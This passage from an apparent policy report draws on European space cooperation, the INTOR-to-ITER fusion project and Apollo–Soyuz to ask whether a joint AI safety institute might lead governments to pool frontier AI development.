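Sweden and Switzerland joined ESRO but not ELDO because they were neutral and a satellite launcher uses the same technology as a long-range missile. The Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi, who had helped to start ESRO, led Italian scientists in opposing their country's membership of ELDO, partly to keep ESRO purely scientific. He predicted disputes over fitting together three rocket stages and a satellite made in four countries. Italy joined anyway, under pressure from Britain and France. The researchers who build a joint safety institute might likewise be among the first to oppose joint AI development.

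### Why Europa never reached orbit

Amaldi was right about the rocket. Blue Streak generally flew well, but the French second stage failed in both its flights in 1967. The German third stage stopped five seconds after ignition in November 1968 and failed again in 1969 because of an electrical fault. In June 1970 a valve leaked, the nose cone did not come off, and the top of the rocket fell into the Caribbean. An improved version, Europa II, broke up two and a half minutes into its first flight, in November 1971, after its guidance computer stopped.

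A commission under the French general Robert Aubinière investigated that last failure. It blamed the secretariat's lack of technical authority. Nobody at ELDO was in charge of making the parts work together, and firms treated its staff as bureaucrats. The computer was a prototype from a fighter-aircraft programme that had since replaced it. In the third stage, the wiring between two sections broke basic rules for separating strong and weak signals.

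Two German companies had made those sections, so national borders were only part of the problem. No one at ELDO had the power to check that components fitted, whether they came from one country or several. The commission thought that a stronger secretariat could have the rocket ready to fly again by the summer of 1973, for up to 27 million accounting units (the organisations' budget unit, worth about one US dollar in the 1960s). Instead, the members stopped the programme in April 1973, while the next rocket was on its way to the launch site.

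Costs had been rising from the start. In 1961 Britain and France had put the initial programme at £70 million, or about 196 million units. By the end of 1964 the estimate was 339 million, with a 40% allowance for technical problems. In 1966 ministers set a ceiling of 626 million for a larger programme that would also place satellites in much higher orbits. Within eighteen months the programme had used up most of the reserve in that ceiling, and a working group put the final cost at between 710 and 770 million.

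Britain refused to pay for any of the excess. Its ministers argued that the launcher cost more than twice as much as its American equivalent and had no worthwhile use in sight. The secretariat then drew up a cheaper plan, but it mostly cut Italian and Belgian work, so those governments demanded compensation. Britain and Italy used a clause in the convention that exempted a member from paying for a "further programme" in which it had declared itself "not interested". In 1969 Britain settled for a final contribution of £11 million and took no part in planning the next rocket.

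Europa was a poor project for such a clause. A country can leave one of several satellite projects without harming the rest, but a rocket is useless without its first stage. The remaining partners had to get Britain to promise to keep selling them Blue Streak, Europa's first stage.

### ESRO's satellites and its turn to applications

ESRO launched three working satellites in 1968, but it also had cost overruns and arguments about who got the work. Two satellites in its TD series turned out to cost at least two or three times the original estimate. ESRO abandoned a planned astronomical satellite that would have cost as much as five or six medium-sized ones. Italy, whose firms had little of the TD work, blocked the 1968 budget.

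Hermann Bondi, ESRO's director general, found a solution in a little-used article of the convention that allowed "special projects", so only the members that wanted one of the TD satellites would pay for it. ESRO cancelled the other and moved some of its experiments to another spacecraft. ESRO could survive these setbacks because it had several projects, whereas ELDO depended on one.

Governments were meanwhile losing interest in pure science. Several wanted satellites for communications, weather forecasting and air traffic, which were likely to bring work for industry and perhaps commercial income. Belgium, France and Germany also wanted a European launcher, and in November 1970 they threatened to form their own space organisation if the others did not support the whole programme. In December France said it would leave ESRO in 1972 unless members agreed to reforms. Britain and Sweden threatened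 to follow, and Bondi warned that ESRO could dissolve.

### The package deal of 1971

Giampiero Puppi, the incoming chairman of ESRO's Council, spent the next months negotiating a compromise, which members approved in December 1971. Every member would have to pay for scientific satellites, but the budget would be at least 27 million units a year, the figure France wanted. Scientists had asked for 43 to 47 million. ESRO also agreed to end research at its Italian laboratory and hand its Swedish rocket range over to Sweden.

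In return, France, Germany, Italy and Britain guaranteed 70 million units a year between them for practical satellite programmes from 1974 to 1980. Smaller members could choose which of these programmes to join. The guarantee mattered because a large country that dropped out would leave the others with a bigger bill. If a country due to pay 20 million of a 100 million project left and the others carried on, each of them would have to pay a quarter more.

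Governments thus had two kinds of programme. Every member paid for the mandatory programme, which in this case was science. Only the members that chose to join an optional programme paid for it and directed it. Proposals for a single space organisation had included this arrangement since 1968, partly to keep Britain in without making it pay for rockets.

### How optional programmes worked

Countries that joined an optional programme could not easily leave it. In ESRO's communications programme, participants agreed on the total cost at the start, and two-thirds of them had to approve the annual budgets and any change in the total. A country could withdraw only if costs rose more than 20% above the agreed sum, not counting inflation. ELDO had no such rule, so after each overrun it was again uncertain which members would stay.

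Participants also expected their firms to receive contracts roughly in proportion to what each country paid, a principle known as "just return". Under ESRO's agreement, staff were to prefer firms in the participating countries where possible, which sometimes led to a worse or more expensive choice.

In 1973 two groups of companies competed to build OTS, an experimental communications satellite. ESRO's staff judged one bid clearly better on price and quality, and found shortcomings in the other's project management and engineering. Six of the nine participating governments rejected the staff's choice, arguing mainly that the weaker bidder had missed out on recent large contracts and might not survive. British companies led both groups, so the dispute was more about the structure of the industry than about one country's share of the work.

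The ground station for the same satellite had similar problems. ESRO expected the German bidder to include a British subcontractor to balance the work between countries. Adding subcontractors raised the company's price from 5.3 to 8.25 million units in a new offer. After ESRO told the company to use its cheapest suppliers, the British firm was no longer in the bid and the price fell to about 6.5 million, including the cost of moving the station to another site. Four governments had wanted the station on their own territory, and the Council took two meetings to choose Italy.

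Just return thus made governments more willing to join and the joint product more costly.

### The package deal of 1973

By 1972 ELDO's members still had no working launcher, and the next version, Europa III, looked too expensive. France's space agency, CNES, had designed a simpler rocket, L3S, later called Ariane. France offered to make it a common project if the other countries paid about 40% of the cost.

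Germany was losing interest in launchers because it thought the United States would launch all but a few European satellites. It preferred to build Spacelab, a laboratory that would fly inside NASA's planned Space Shuttle. Britain wanted support for Marots, a communications satellite for ships. It had also proposed a single European agency whose members could choose how much to pay towards each programme.

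Ministers agreed in principle in December 1972 to pursue the launcher and Spacelab together, but by the following July several governments had still not committed enough money. NASA needed an answer on Spacelab by mid-August. On the night of 31 July, Charles Hanin, the Belgian minister in the chair, privately asked each delegation for the most it could pay. He later compared the meeting to "an extraordinary game of poker" in which each country would support the others' projects only if they supported its own. Italy could not commit, so ministers entered the missing money under "Italy and others" and signed at five in the morning.

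| Country | L3S launcher (445 million units) | Spacelab (308 million) | Marots (about 60 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 62.5% | 10% | 15% |
| West Germany | About 18.5%, half of it subject to review | 52.55% | 20% |
| United Kingdom | About 2.5% | 6.3% | 56% |
| Belgium | 5% | 4.2% | 1% |
| Italy and others | 6% | 21.1% | 8% |

Denmark, the Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland promised smaller amounts. Going by these figures, France would pay about 40 million units towards the other two projects, while its partners would pay about 167 million towards its launcher. Britain would pay about 31 million towards the other projects, nearly as much as it paid for its own.

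Michael Heseltine, the British minister responsible, told Parliament that Britain had not changed its attitude to a European launcher and was not a participant in L3S (Hansard, *European launcher*). Britain's money would pay for work by British companies, and France would put a similar sum into Marots. An optional programme let a government help a project it did not believe in and get something in return. Switzerland, which had stayed out of ELDO because of the military uses of rockets, promised 1.15% of the cost of L3S.

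Governments also shared control of Ariane much less than they had shared control of Europa. CNES would manage the project, a French firm would be the main contractor, and France would bear most of the risk. European governments fixed ELDO's management problem by putting one country in charge. That arrangement is closer to Forethought's plan for an American majority than to a partnership of equals.

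Ten governments signed ESA's convention on 30 May 1975, and the agency started work the next day, though the convention came into force only in 1980, according to ESA's *European Space Conference, 1975*. Ariane first flew in December 1979 and became a successful launcher.

### Three explanations for the merger

One explanation is that ESRO had built up the staff, procedures and reputation that a larger agency needed. In a study of its history, ESA described its organisation as "essentially based on ESRO's". The new agency took over ESRO's activities but only "selected residual activities" of ELDO, a British minister told the House of Lords (Hansard, 1975). ESRO's successes in 1968 had also made ministers more willing to extend its life and give it work on applications.

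But ESRO's staff did not create the demand for a launcher, and governments chose CNES to manage it. A good technical record also did not secure ESRO's future, as the threats of 1970 show. If this explanation is right, a safety institute with a record of finishing projects would gain related tasks and supply people and rules to a later pooled project, but governments would still need another reason to start that project.

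The bargain between governments better explains the timing. Ministers had discussed an integrated space programme since the mid-1960s, but they agreed on one only when France, Germany and Britain each had a project that needed the others' money and NASA's deadline limited the time for negotiation. The three governments did not need to share a view of Europe's future in space. Much of the bargaining took place in the European Space Conference, a meeting of ministers separate from ESRO, so governments could probably have reached a bargain without a research body. But ESRO gave them a tested form of optional programme and an organisation to run several of the projects.

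On this account, countries would pool AI development if they wanted different things and could trade them. One might want a shared data centre on its territory, another models in its own languages, and a third a project on chips. The safety institute would be a convenient legal home for the deal. Safety research might also become the part that every country must pay for, while its budget shrank. In July 1970 ministers planned about 37 million units a year for ESRO's science, but the 1971 deal guaranteed only 27 million.

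The third explanation is dependence on American launchers. In 1970 American officials offered Europe a general promise of launches if it paid for about a tenth of NASA's next big programme, or roughly $1 billion. The promise would not cover any communications satellite that two-thirds of the members of Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, judged harmful to Intelsat. In 1972 NASA said it would attach conditions to launching Symphonie, a French and German communications satellite, unless the satellite remained experimental. Many in the French government concluded that Europe must have its own rocket.

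Other governments drew different conclusions from the same facts. Britain considered the offer in the 1970 talks reasonable and saw no need for a launcher, and Germany chose to work with NASA. Britain responded in 2026 much as it had in 1970, when its ministers negotiated for access to new American models. Dependence explains why France was ready to pay for most of Ariane, but not why its partners paid for the rest. If dependence is the main cause of pooled development, a safety institute matters mostly because it shows governments that they are dependent, for example when testers lose access. Partial access would probably divide the institute's members, as it divided European governments in the 1970s, and a clear refusal would be more likely to unite them.

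These explanations are compatible, and ELDO's failure is another. Energy Daily's *Fifty years of European cooperation in space* (2014), which reprints an ESA announcement of a later book by Krige, attributes the single agency to ESRO's tight finances, ELDO's troubles and the turn towards NASA in the early 1970s. The trade between governments seems to best explain why they agreed in 1973, while ESRO's influence is clearest in the kind of agency they set up. On that reading, ESRO was a modest stepping stone that made a merger easier to carry out and may have made it slightly more likely.

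### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The biggest difference between the two cases is that private companies already build frontier AI. European firms in the 1960s needed governments to pay for rockets, so they campaigned for a joint programme and in 1961 founded a lobby, Eurospace, with 47 member companies and trade associations. The joint rocket programme gave them contracts, whereas a pooled AI project would threaten the leading AI companies' main business. Governments would have to persuade those companies' investors and staff, and the companies could keep improving their models while ministers negotiated.

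Europe was also catching up with two countries that could already reach orbit. A late European rocket was still useful because it gave Europe a launcher the United States could not withhold. A pooled AI project that ran late might also make its members more independent, but it would not slow a race between the leading developers.

Space programmes also divide more easily than frontier models. Ministers in 1973 had a rocket, a laboratory and a satellite to share out, and each project could go ahead even if another failed. A training run does not split into national projects in any obvious way, although governments could divide up data centres, applications and safety work. Just return would be hard to apply if only a few firms in one or two member countries could do the most important work.

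ESRO's scientists did not need ELDO's rocket either, since they could buy launches from the United States. This fits the earlier finding that researchers can often do useful work without a joint frontier model. But because ESRO could buy the launches it needed, its success is weak evidence of what would happen if safety researchers could not get the access they needed.

Finally, the process was slow. Seventeen years passed between ELDO's convention and Ariane's first flight, and governments spent much of that time on a rocket they abandoned. European ministers could accept the delay because a European rocket would still be useful even if rivals built theirs first. Governments that expect AGI within a few years could not count on a second attempt.

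## From the INTOR workshops to ITER

Fusion energy is a better test than the European space programme of whether joint research leads governments to joint development, because the joint research came first. Starting in 1978, scientists from the Soviet Union, the United States, Japan and the European Community studied a proposed shared reactor in a series of workshops called INTOR. In 1988 the same four parties began designing ITER, the reactor now under construction in southern France.

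### Why the next machine cost too much for one country

A tokamak is a machine that uses magnets to hold a plasma, an extremely hot gas of charged particles, in a ring-shaped chamber. If the plasma stays hot and dense enough for long enough, hydrogen nuclei in it fuse and release energy. Soviet physicists had a breakthrough with the design in the late 1960s, and other countries then adopted it. A larger plasma holds its heat better, so progress meant building bigger machines. In the 1970s the United States, Japan and the European Community each began a large tokamak. The European one, JET, set a record in 1997 when its fusion power reached 65% of the power put in.

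The next machine had to produce far more power than it used. *Pre-ITER History Chronicled by Stacey* (Dean 2011), a review of the American team leader's memoir, reports that in 1979 the INTOR teams estimated it would cost $1.5 billion to $2.3 billion. That would have taken the entire US fusion budget for three to five years, even at the budget's 1984 peak of $469 million. Masayoshi Sugihara, a Japanese physicist who worked on INTOR, recalls that no country was sure it could pay for such a machine, so INTOR was "a kind of safety net" (ITER's *INTOR*).

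### How INTOR worked

Evgeny Velikhov, the head of the Soviet fusion programme, proposed the INTOR study to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and its steering committee first met in Vienna in November 1978. Most of the work took place in national laboratories. Delegates met in Vienna two to four times a year, usually for two weeks, and took home assignments they called "homework". At the January 1984 session, each party presented papers on the hardest technical problems, and together they agreed what the home teams would do before the next session in May (Stacey, 1984, in *Report on Foreign Travel*). The International Network's national offices divide up their joint tests in much the same way.

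By October 1979 the teams had written a 650-page report. They concluded that governments could start building a reactor and have it running by about 1990 if they expanded the supporting research at once. The heads of the national fusion programmes endorsed the findings but would not commit to construction. The teams kept refining their concept for most of another decade. Andrei Kukushkin, a Soviet participant, says that after about three years "things started cycling" and he began to doubt that anyone would build the machine.

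Until the late 1980s, INTOR was a fairly clear case of encapsulation. Its scientists answered the governments' question within a year, and the governments responded by asking for more study.

### From Geneva to Cadarache

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan cooled relations with the West, and after a summit at Versailles in 1982 Western governments discussed fusion cooperation without the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. Velikhov, who had known him since university, suggested fusion cooperation as a subject for Gorbachev's visit to Paris that October. Velikhov told Petrov (2015), in *Evgeny Velikhov*, that President Mitterrand liked the idea and that it reached the agenda of the Geneva summit in November, where Gorbachev met Ronald Reagan for the first time. The last of the 13 points in their joint statement called for the widest practicable cooperation on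 fusion. After a second summit, in Reykjavik in October 1986, officials from the four parties set up the project, and in March 1987 they named it ITER.

Designing ITER took thirteen years. From 1988 to 1990 about 50 physicists and engineers worked on the concept at Garching, near Munich, according to the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics' *Milestones*. A second phase began in 1992 with about 240 staff in Garching, San Diego and Naka, Japan. The parties approved a final design in June 1998 but already doubted that they could afford it. The United States withdrew that December because of the cost. Europe, Japan and Russia carried on with a less ambitious reactor, which they hoped to build for about half the price, and approved the new design in July 2001 (Federici, Casci and colleagues (2026), in *ITER Key Historical Events*).

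In January 2003 China asked to join ITER and President George W. Bush announced that the United States would return. South Korea joined later that year and India in December 2005.

By then the parties had spent years arguing about where to build the reactor. Canada offered a site in 2001 but withdrew at the end of 2003, which left Cadarache in France and Rokkasho in Japan. Europe had chosen Cadarache over a Spanish site, and compensated Spain by putting the agency that manages Europe's contribution in Barcelona. Ministers settled on Cadarache in June 2005. In return, Japan got related fusion projects on its territory and the right to supply the most staff. The EU and France agreed to pay half the cost and the other members 10% each (Limpens, in *ITER*). When India joined as the sixth non-European partner, each of those partners' shares fell to about 9%.

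The seven members signed the ITER Agreement in Paris in November 2006, and it came into force in October 2007.

### Costs and delays

Members contribute mostly components rather than money, building them at home and shipping them to Cadarache. These contributions account for 85–90% of the project's funds, according to Åberg's *The ways and means of ITER* (2021). Because each member wants to learn how to build a reactor, several often make the same component. Akko Maas, an ITER official, told Åberg that any engineer would want a single manufacturer for the vacuum vessel, the chamber that holds the plasma and serves as the first safety barrier, but Europe is making five of its nine sections and South Korea the other four. Åberg sees the arrangement as a compromise that kept the members in the project, much as guaranteed contracts for national firms kept members in ESRO.

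In May 2010, after signing the agreement, the members still had to agree on the reactor's specifications, timetable and cost, according to the European Commission (2010). Construction began that year. The members originally planned to produce the first plasma in 2018, but in 2016 they moved the date to 2025. Under a plan presented in 2024, research operation would start in about 2034. Experiments with deuterium and tritium, the two forms of hydrogen that a power station would burn, would follow in about 2039.

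Faulty parts caused some of the delay. In May 2022 engineers lowered the first section of the reactor's core into place, then found cracks in its cooling pipes and errors in its shape that would have made it impossible to weld to its neighbours. They had to lift it out in July 2023. The cracks came from how contractors bent, welded and treated the pipes, and could have happened with a single manufacturer too. Assembly has since gone faster. Engineers installed the seventh of the nine sections in November 2026, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026).

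The Congressional Research Service estimates that ITER's cost has risen from $18 billion to $32.4 billion in 2023 dollars, a figure from The Economist that Antena 3's *Cum a ajuns Rusia să colaboreze la cel mai mare reactor termonuclear* repeats. INTOR's 1979 cost estimates come to roughly $6–10 billion in 2023 prices, though they were for a different design.

### Whether INTOR led to ITER

Dean thinks a joint reactor would probably not have been a credible proposal in Geneva without INTOR. Velikhov similarly says all the parties were ready for his idea because they had already worked together on INTOR. Many of INTOR's participants moved to the ITER design team, and one of them, Ken Tomabechi, became its first director. Kukushkin says ITER's figures are not very different from INTOR's.

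The people who worked on both projects are better evidence of INTOR's influence on ITER than the similar design figures. Teams using the same physics to design a reactor for the same purpose would probably have reached similar numbers anyway, and ITER still needed its own long design phase. Velikhov matters most, since he proposed both projects. But he had run the Soviet fusion programme since 1973 and had known Gorbachev for even longer, so he could have made his 1985 proposal without INTOR. Most of those who credit INTOR worked on it or in the same field, and had reason to think well of it.

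The decision came from national leaders who wanted a symbol of better relations. Gorbachev was trying to get his country out of the tensions and costs of the Cold War, and Velikhov remembers that Gorbachev's advisers were also considering a joint particle accelerator. Michael Roberts, who led the American fusion delegation, heard that Reagan liked the idea of American and Soviet engineers living and working together (Degitz (2015), in *Michael Roberts*). An accelerator could have served both leaders' purposes.

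INTOR had done little to change what the leaders of the national programmes wanted. Europe was designing its own next machine, NET, and Japan was designing another, FER. Both competed with ITER for money. Many European scientists distrusted ITER as a political project of the two superpowers and doubted it would happen. Neofunctionalists would have expected years of joint work to weaken these preferences.

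Other ties could also have done INTOR's job. American and Soviet fusion scientists had exchanged results since the 1950s, and Roberts credits much of the trust to the annual meetings of a bilateral committee. In the American Physical Society's *The ITER Agreement*, he also says that the Western plan drawn up after Versailles led to talks with the Soviet Union, whereas Velikhov remembers the Versailles talks stalling. The European countries had learned to act as a single partner through JET. Even NET, nominally a rival to ITER, had a team at Garching whose work contributed to ITER's design.

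INTOR was most likely a modest stepping stone. Without it, Reagan and Gorbachev would probably still have looked for a scientific project to announce, but they might not have chosen a fusion reactor. INTOR let them choose one that experts from all four parties had already judged feasible.

INTOR's example is less encouraging for a joint AI safety institute than it sounds, because INTOR was a study of the machine that governments later agreed to build. A closer equivalent would be an international team that spent ten years designing a pooled AI project. Safety institutes test models that companies have built, and ministers would not learn from their reports how to build one together. An institute could commission such a design if its members wanted one.

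### How long it took

| Step | Date | Years since INTOR's first meeting |
|---|---|---|
| INTOR's steering committee meets | November 1978 | 0 |
| Geneva summit | November 1985 | 7 |
| Work on ITER's concept begins | April 1988 | 9 |
| Members sign the ITER Agreement | November 2006 | 28 |
| Construction begins | August 2010 | Almost 32 |
| Research operation begins, as planned | About 2034 | About 55 |
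| Deuterium-tritium experiments begin, as planned | About 2039 | About 60 |

The International Network first met in November 2024. If it followed the timetable from INTOR to ITER, national leaders would take up the idea of a joint AI project in 2031, sign an agreement in 2052 and start building in 2056.

Even the first seven years would be a long time in AI. If the length of hacking tasks that AI systems can complete unaided kept doubling every eight months, the rate the British government reported, it would grow more than a thousandfold over those years. The trend can't be relied on to last that long, but even if the doubling time were four times longer, the tasks would become about six times as long. A joint institute would then be studying very different systems from those it was set up to study, and the governments that wanted to pool development might find that the race was over.

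A pooled AI project would avoid some of fusion's delays, because companies already know how to train frontier models, whereas ITER's members are building a machine that nobody has built before. ITER's political delays are a better guide to how long such a project might take. Seven years passed between INTOR's first meeting and the Geneva summit, and more than five between the approval of the cheaper design and the signing of the agreement. Engineering was not the main obstacle in those twelve years. Governments would probably argue at least as hard about where to put an AI project's data centres and who held the model weights as they did about siting ITER at Cadarache.

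Urgency could shorten these arguments. In 1988, fusion's supporters expected East-West cooperation to last 15 to 20 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Star Is Waiting to Be Born*, and no government faced a deadline. But ministers in a hurry could also skip the preliminary research and negotiate directly, and the institute would then have contributed little to the result.

### Why governments could tolerate pooling in fusion

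The main fusion powers declassified their research in 1958. Åberg argues that fusion suited diplomacy because it was important and prestigious but far from producing usable results. A government could share its knowledge without giving up a product its companies could sell or helping a rival to sell one soon.

Fusion reactors also had little military use, but some officials in Washington doubted this. The defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and his deputy Richard Perle opposed the Soviet proposal. Charles Newstead, a physicist at the State Department, remembered "shouting matches" in the White House with officials who feared that cooperation would reveal the secrets of Reagan's planned missile defence system (ITER's *Conceived in Geneva, born in Reykjavik, baptized in Vienna*). If officials fought that hard over a technology that was already public, they would fight much harder over frontier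 AI, which armed forces want to use now.

The Soviet Union was also an equal in fusion. Velikhov said fusion was one of the few fields in which his country could work on the same terms as anyone. Each side could learn from the other without giving away a lead.

These conditions have helped the project survive serious quarrels. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reports that Russia is still a member despite European sanctions. In February 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia delivered one of the reactor's six ring-shaped magnets. The same conditions also help explain why the project has been so slow. Since nobody expected to profit from fusion soon, governments lost little by waiting, and the United States could leave for four years without worrying that the others would gain a decisive advantage.

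Governments have more reason to hurry with AI than they did with fusion, but they also have more reason not to share it, because companies already sell frontier models and states compete over them.

Fusion is starting to look more like AI. Private investment rose from about $7 billion in 2024 to $10 billion in 2025, according to figures Antena 3 relays, and the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems expects to produce its first plasma by 2027, years before ITER. In February 2026 an international database listed 66 private fusion projects and 116 public ones (Techniques de l'Ingénieur, *Fusion nucléaire*, 2026). France, ITER's host, announced its own ten-year fusion strategy in November 2026 (World Nuclear News, *France launches roadmap for fusion energy development*, 2026). A national strategy can support a joint project or compete with it, and no member has left ITER over commercial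 rivalry. But governments that joined when fusion was a distant prospect might be less willing to sign the same agreement today.

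## From Apollo–Soyuz to the International Space Station

The INTOR fusion workshops continued until ITER replaced them, but American and Soviet cooperation in human spaceflight stopped after one joint flight in 1975 and resumed on a much larger scale in the 1990s. According to Hackaday's *The Apollo-Soyuz Legacy Lives On, Fifty Years Later* (2025), that flight led directly to the American shuttle's visits to the Russian station Mir, and through them to the International Space Station. If so, a joint AI safety institute might help bring about pooled development even after governments had closed it.

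### One flight and a long gap

President Kennedy proposed a joint U.S.-Soviet moon landing to the United Nations in 1963, but the idea lost momentum after his death. It returned in 1970, after the Americans had reached the moon. In May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, agreed that an American Apollo spacecraft would dock with a Soviet Soyuz, and the two met in orbit in July 1975 (Logsdon and Millar (2001), in *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Human Space Flight*).

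The engineers chose a plan that let each side keep most of its designs to itself. The Soviet team had turned down an earlier idea, docking with the American station Skylab, partly because it would have had to hand over sensitive information and might have received little in return. Both countries' docking systems used a probe on one craft and a cone on the other, and neither side wanted the passive part. *Androgynous Coupling and the Engineering of Peace* (Jenks, 2021) recounts that they settled on a ring that could serve as either the active or the passive part. Each country then built its own ring to a common standard.

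Both governments expected more joint flights. In May 1977 NASA and the Soviet Academy of Sciences initialled an agreement to study docking the shuttle with a Soviet Salyut station and to consider an international space platform. President Carter did not pursue it, because of Soviet human rights abuses and then the invasion of Afghanistan. In 1982 the Reagan administration let the general agreement on space cooperation lapse. The two countries signed a new one in 1987 that covered sixteen areas but not human spaceflight.

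### How Russia joined the station

In July 1991 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to exchange an astronaut and a cosmonaut. The Soviet side also wanted the shuttle to dock with Mir. The Bush administration refused, reportedly because officials in three departments worried about national security and technology transfer. The Soviet Union dissolved that December. Six months later Bush and Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, agreed to a docking.

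The United States already had a station project, Freedom, with Japan, Canada and nine European countries, but in early 1993 some of President Clinton's advisers wanted to cancel it, and he ordered a cheaper design. In June the House of Representatives approved the station's budget by 216 votes to 215. Russia was planning a successor to Mir, and the heads of its space agency and of Energia, the country's main human spaceflight company, had proposed merging the two projects to save "billions of dollars".

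Clinton had other reasons to agree. Yeltsin was fighting his parliament for political survival, and Clinton wanted a visible way to support him. American officials also feared that unemployed Russian rocket engineers would sell their skills to hostile governments. Russia had contracted to sell India two rocket engines and the technology to make more, which Washington regarded as a breach of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement that restricts missile exports. On 15 July 1993, under threat of sanctions, Russia agreed to follow the regime's rules and withhold the technology, though it would still deliver the engines. The next day the two space agencies agreed to study a larger Russian role in the station.

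In September the governments agreed on three phases: shuttle flights to Mir, a small interim station, and then the full station with the other partners. The United States would pay Russia $400 million for the early work. By 1995 NASA expected to buy nearly $650 million of Russian goods and services over four years, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Space* (1995). Washington strained relations with its existing partners by settling most of this with Moscow before asking them to invite Russia. An American-led AI coalition might admit a rival in the same way.

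Shuttles docked with Mir nine times between June 1995 and June 1998. In January 1998 the partner governments signed a new treaty that included Russia. That December a shuttle crew joined the station's first two modules, the Russian-built Zarya and the American Node 1. The partnership had made the United States dependent on Russian parts, and NASA prepared a substitute in case a later Russian module did not arrive.

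### What lasted through the gap

The docking design is the part of Apollo–Soyuz that most clearly survived. In 1976 a team at Energia under Vladimir Syromyatnikov, who had led the Soviet docking work for Apollo–Soyuz, began designing a successor. It was heavier, and the metal petals that guided the rings together pointed inwards instead of outwards. According to a history of the design in The Space Review, an online magazine, Energia made it the standard port for its new projects, including the Soviet shuttle Buran. Mir had two of these ports for Buran, but the shuttle never visited.

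When the American shuttle needed to dock with Mir, its main contractor, Rockwell, bought a matching port from Energia and had it adapted to the shuttle's wiring. Atlantis used that port in 1995 for the first shuttle docking with Mir. Engineers later upgraded the same unit, and Endeavour carried it on the mission that joined the first two modules of the International Space Station.

Apollo–Soyuz was only partly responsible for the docking design. Syromyatnikov's team had been working on similar docking rings since 1968, before the joint project began, and Jenks thinks the Americans had the idea at about the same time. The flight gave the two countries a common standard and a first test in orbit. After that, the design survived because Energia wanted it for Soviet spacecraft.

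Syromyatnikov is also the best evidence that personal ties lasted. He had taught himself English and become a friend of his NASA counterpart, Caldwell Johnson, who gave way to him on the number of petals despite complaints from American colleagues. Two decades later he was still the docking system's chief designer. But the officials who made the 1992 agreements were new to the work. Daniel Goldin had just come to NASA from a career in national security programmes, and Yuri Koptev, the first head of Russia's space agency, came from the ministry that oversaw the military industry. They first met that June. The old ties probably helped more in carrying out the agreements than in making them.

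The two countries also learned that they could exchange safety data, even when it embarrassed one of them. Trust was low beforehand. According to NASA's *The Partnership*, *Aviation Week* published articles in 1974, based on conversations with some NASA astronauts, that called Soyuz a marginal design. During the second of the flight's two dockings, the Soviet crew felt two hard jolts. The Soviet flight director, Alexei Eliseev, recalled that the Americans at first denied having fired Apollo's side thrusters, but accepted it once the flight data showed that they had. Syromyatnikov later said the Soviet side was also partly to blame. Both sides played the incident down in public.

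Data exchange was more routine in the 1990s. Energia's tests showed that docking became much less reliable at the slow approach speed planned for the shuttle, so the shuttle fired its thrusters at contact to push the latches into place. Logsdon and Millar's account does not suggest that the earlier exchange influenced the governments' decision to work together again.

The Soviet Union also prepared all its later international missions at a test site it had built for Apollo–Soyuz, outside its secret facilities so that Americans could visit.

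### Whether the station needed Apollo–Soyuz

The events of 1991 and 1992 come close to a test of how much these survivors mattered. In July 1991 Syromyatnikov was available, and his port had been on public view since the 1989 Paris Air Show, but the United States still refused to dock with Mir. Eleven months later it agreed. The port and its designer were the same, but the Soviet Union had dissolved. In 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, also credited the political rapprochement with making possible projects that had been unimaginable a few years earlier.

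Without Apollo–Soyuz, the partners would probably still have tried to build a station, since Freedom's 1988 agreement did not involve the Soviet Union. They would probably still have invited Russia, because their reasons came from the Soviet collapse and the station's budget. Russia's entry may have saved the project. A year after the one-vote margin, the House approved the redesigned station by more than a hundred votes, although the cheaper design must also have helped.

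Apollo–Soyuz probably sped up the work of docking the shuttle with Mir. The first joint flight came almost five years after the engineers first met in October 1970, while the shuttle first docked with Mir three years after the agreement of June 1992. The difference of nearly two years is a rough estimate of the time saved by having an existing port, since the projects differed in many other ways. Some of that time would have been saved anyway, because Energia needed a port for Buran. Judged by what would have happened without it, Apollo–Soyuz was at most a small stepping stone, and Hackaday's claim is too strong.

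The station led to little wider cooperation. In December 2000 Logsdon and Millar asked ten specialists in Russian affairs and security what it had changed. Most saw large effects inside the Russian space industry, which had moved towards civilian work and set up offices to control exports. They saw much less effect on relations between the United States and Russia. One doubted that the station did much to limit the spread of missiles, since it involved few of Russia's rocket engineers and the basic technology was fifty years old. These were judgements, and nobody had tried to measure the effects directly.

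### Dormancy

An early project is dormant if it builds nothing further itself but what remains of it makes a later decision easier. Apollo–Soyuz was dormant from 1975 until the early 1990s. Dormancy differs from spillover because the pressure for the later project comes from elsewhere, not from the early one.

Governments might close a joint AI safety institute, or let it fade, and then years later, after an accident or a change of government, decide to build AI together. The table lists what the institute could leave them. The periods in the last column are rough guesses.

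| What the institute leaves | What happened to the space equivalent | How long it might stay useful for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks for testing models | No close equivalent | Two to four years |
| Common formats for running tests and reporting accidents | Energia redesigned the docking port, and shuttles used it twenty years later | Perhaps ten years, if someone keeps revising them |
| Secure test sites | The Soviet site served later international missions | Many years for the building and access rules, a few for the computers |
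| People who have worked together | Syromyatnikov led docking design in both periods | As long as they stay in the field |
| Legal agreements | The general agreement lapsed in 1982 | Until a government lets them lapse |

Test tasks would become outdated fastest. Suppose an institute writes hacking tests whose hardest tasks are eight times as long as those current models can complete. If the length models can manage keeps doubling every eight months, models will complete the hardest tasks within two years. Tasks 64 times as long would last four years. Each doubling of the hardest task's length adds only eight months, and long tasks are expensive to write and check.

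Formats should last longer because they depend less on what models can do. Future testers will still need to set up tests the same way to compare results. But a format also needs a regular user. Energia kept revising its docking port because it needed one for its own spacecraft. An accident-reporting form could outlive the institute that wrote it if companies filled it in every week, but it would probably disappear with the institute if nobody else used it.

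Because the International Network is loosely structured, much of its work would survive in the national offices if the members stopped meeting. More would be lost if an institute with its own building and staff closed, though it could reduce the loss by publishing its methods and lending copies of its tools to members.

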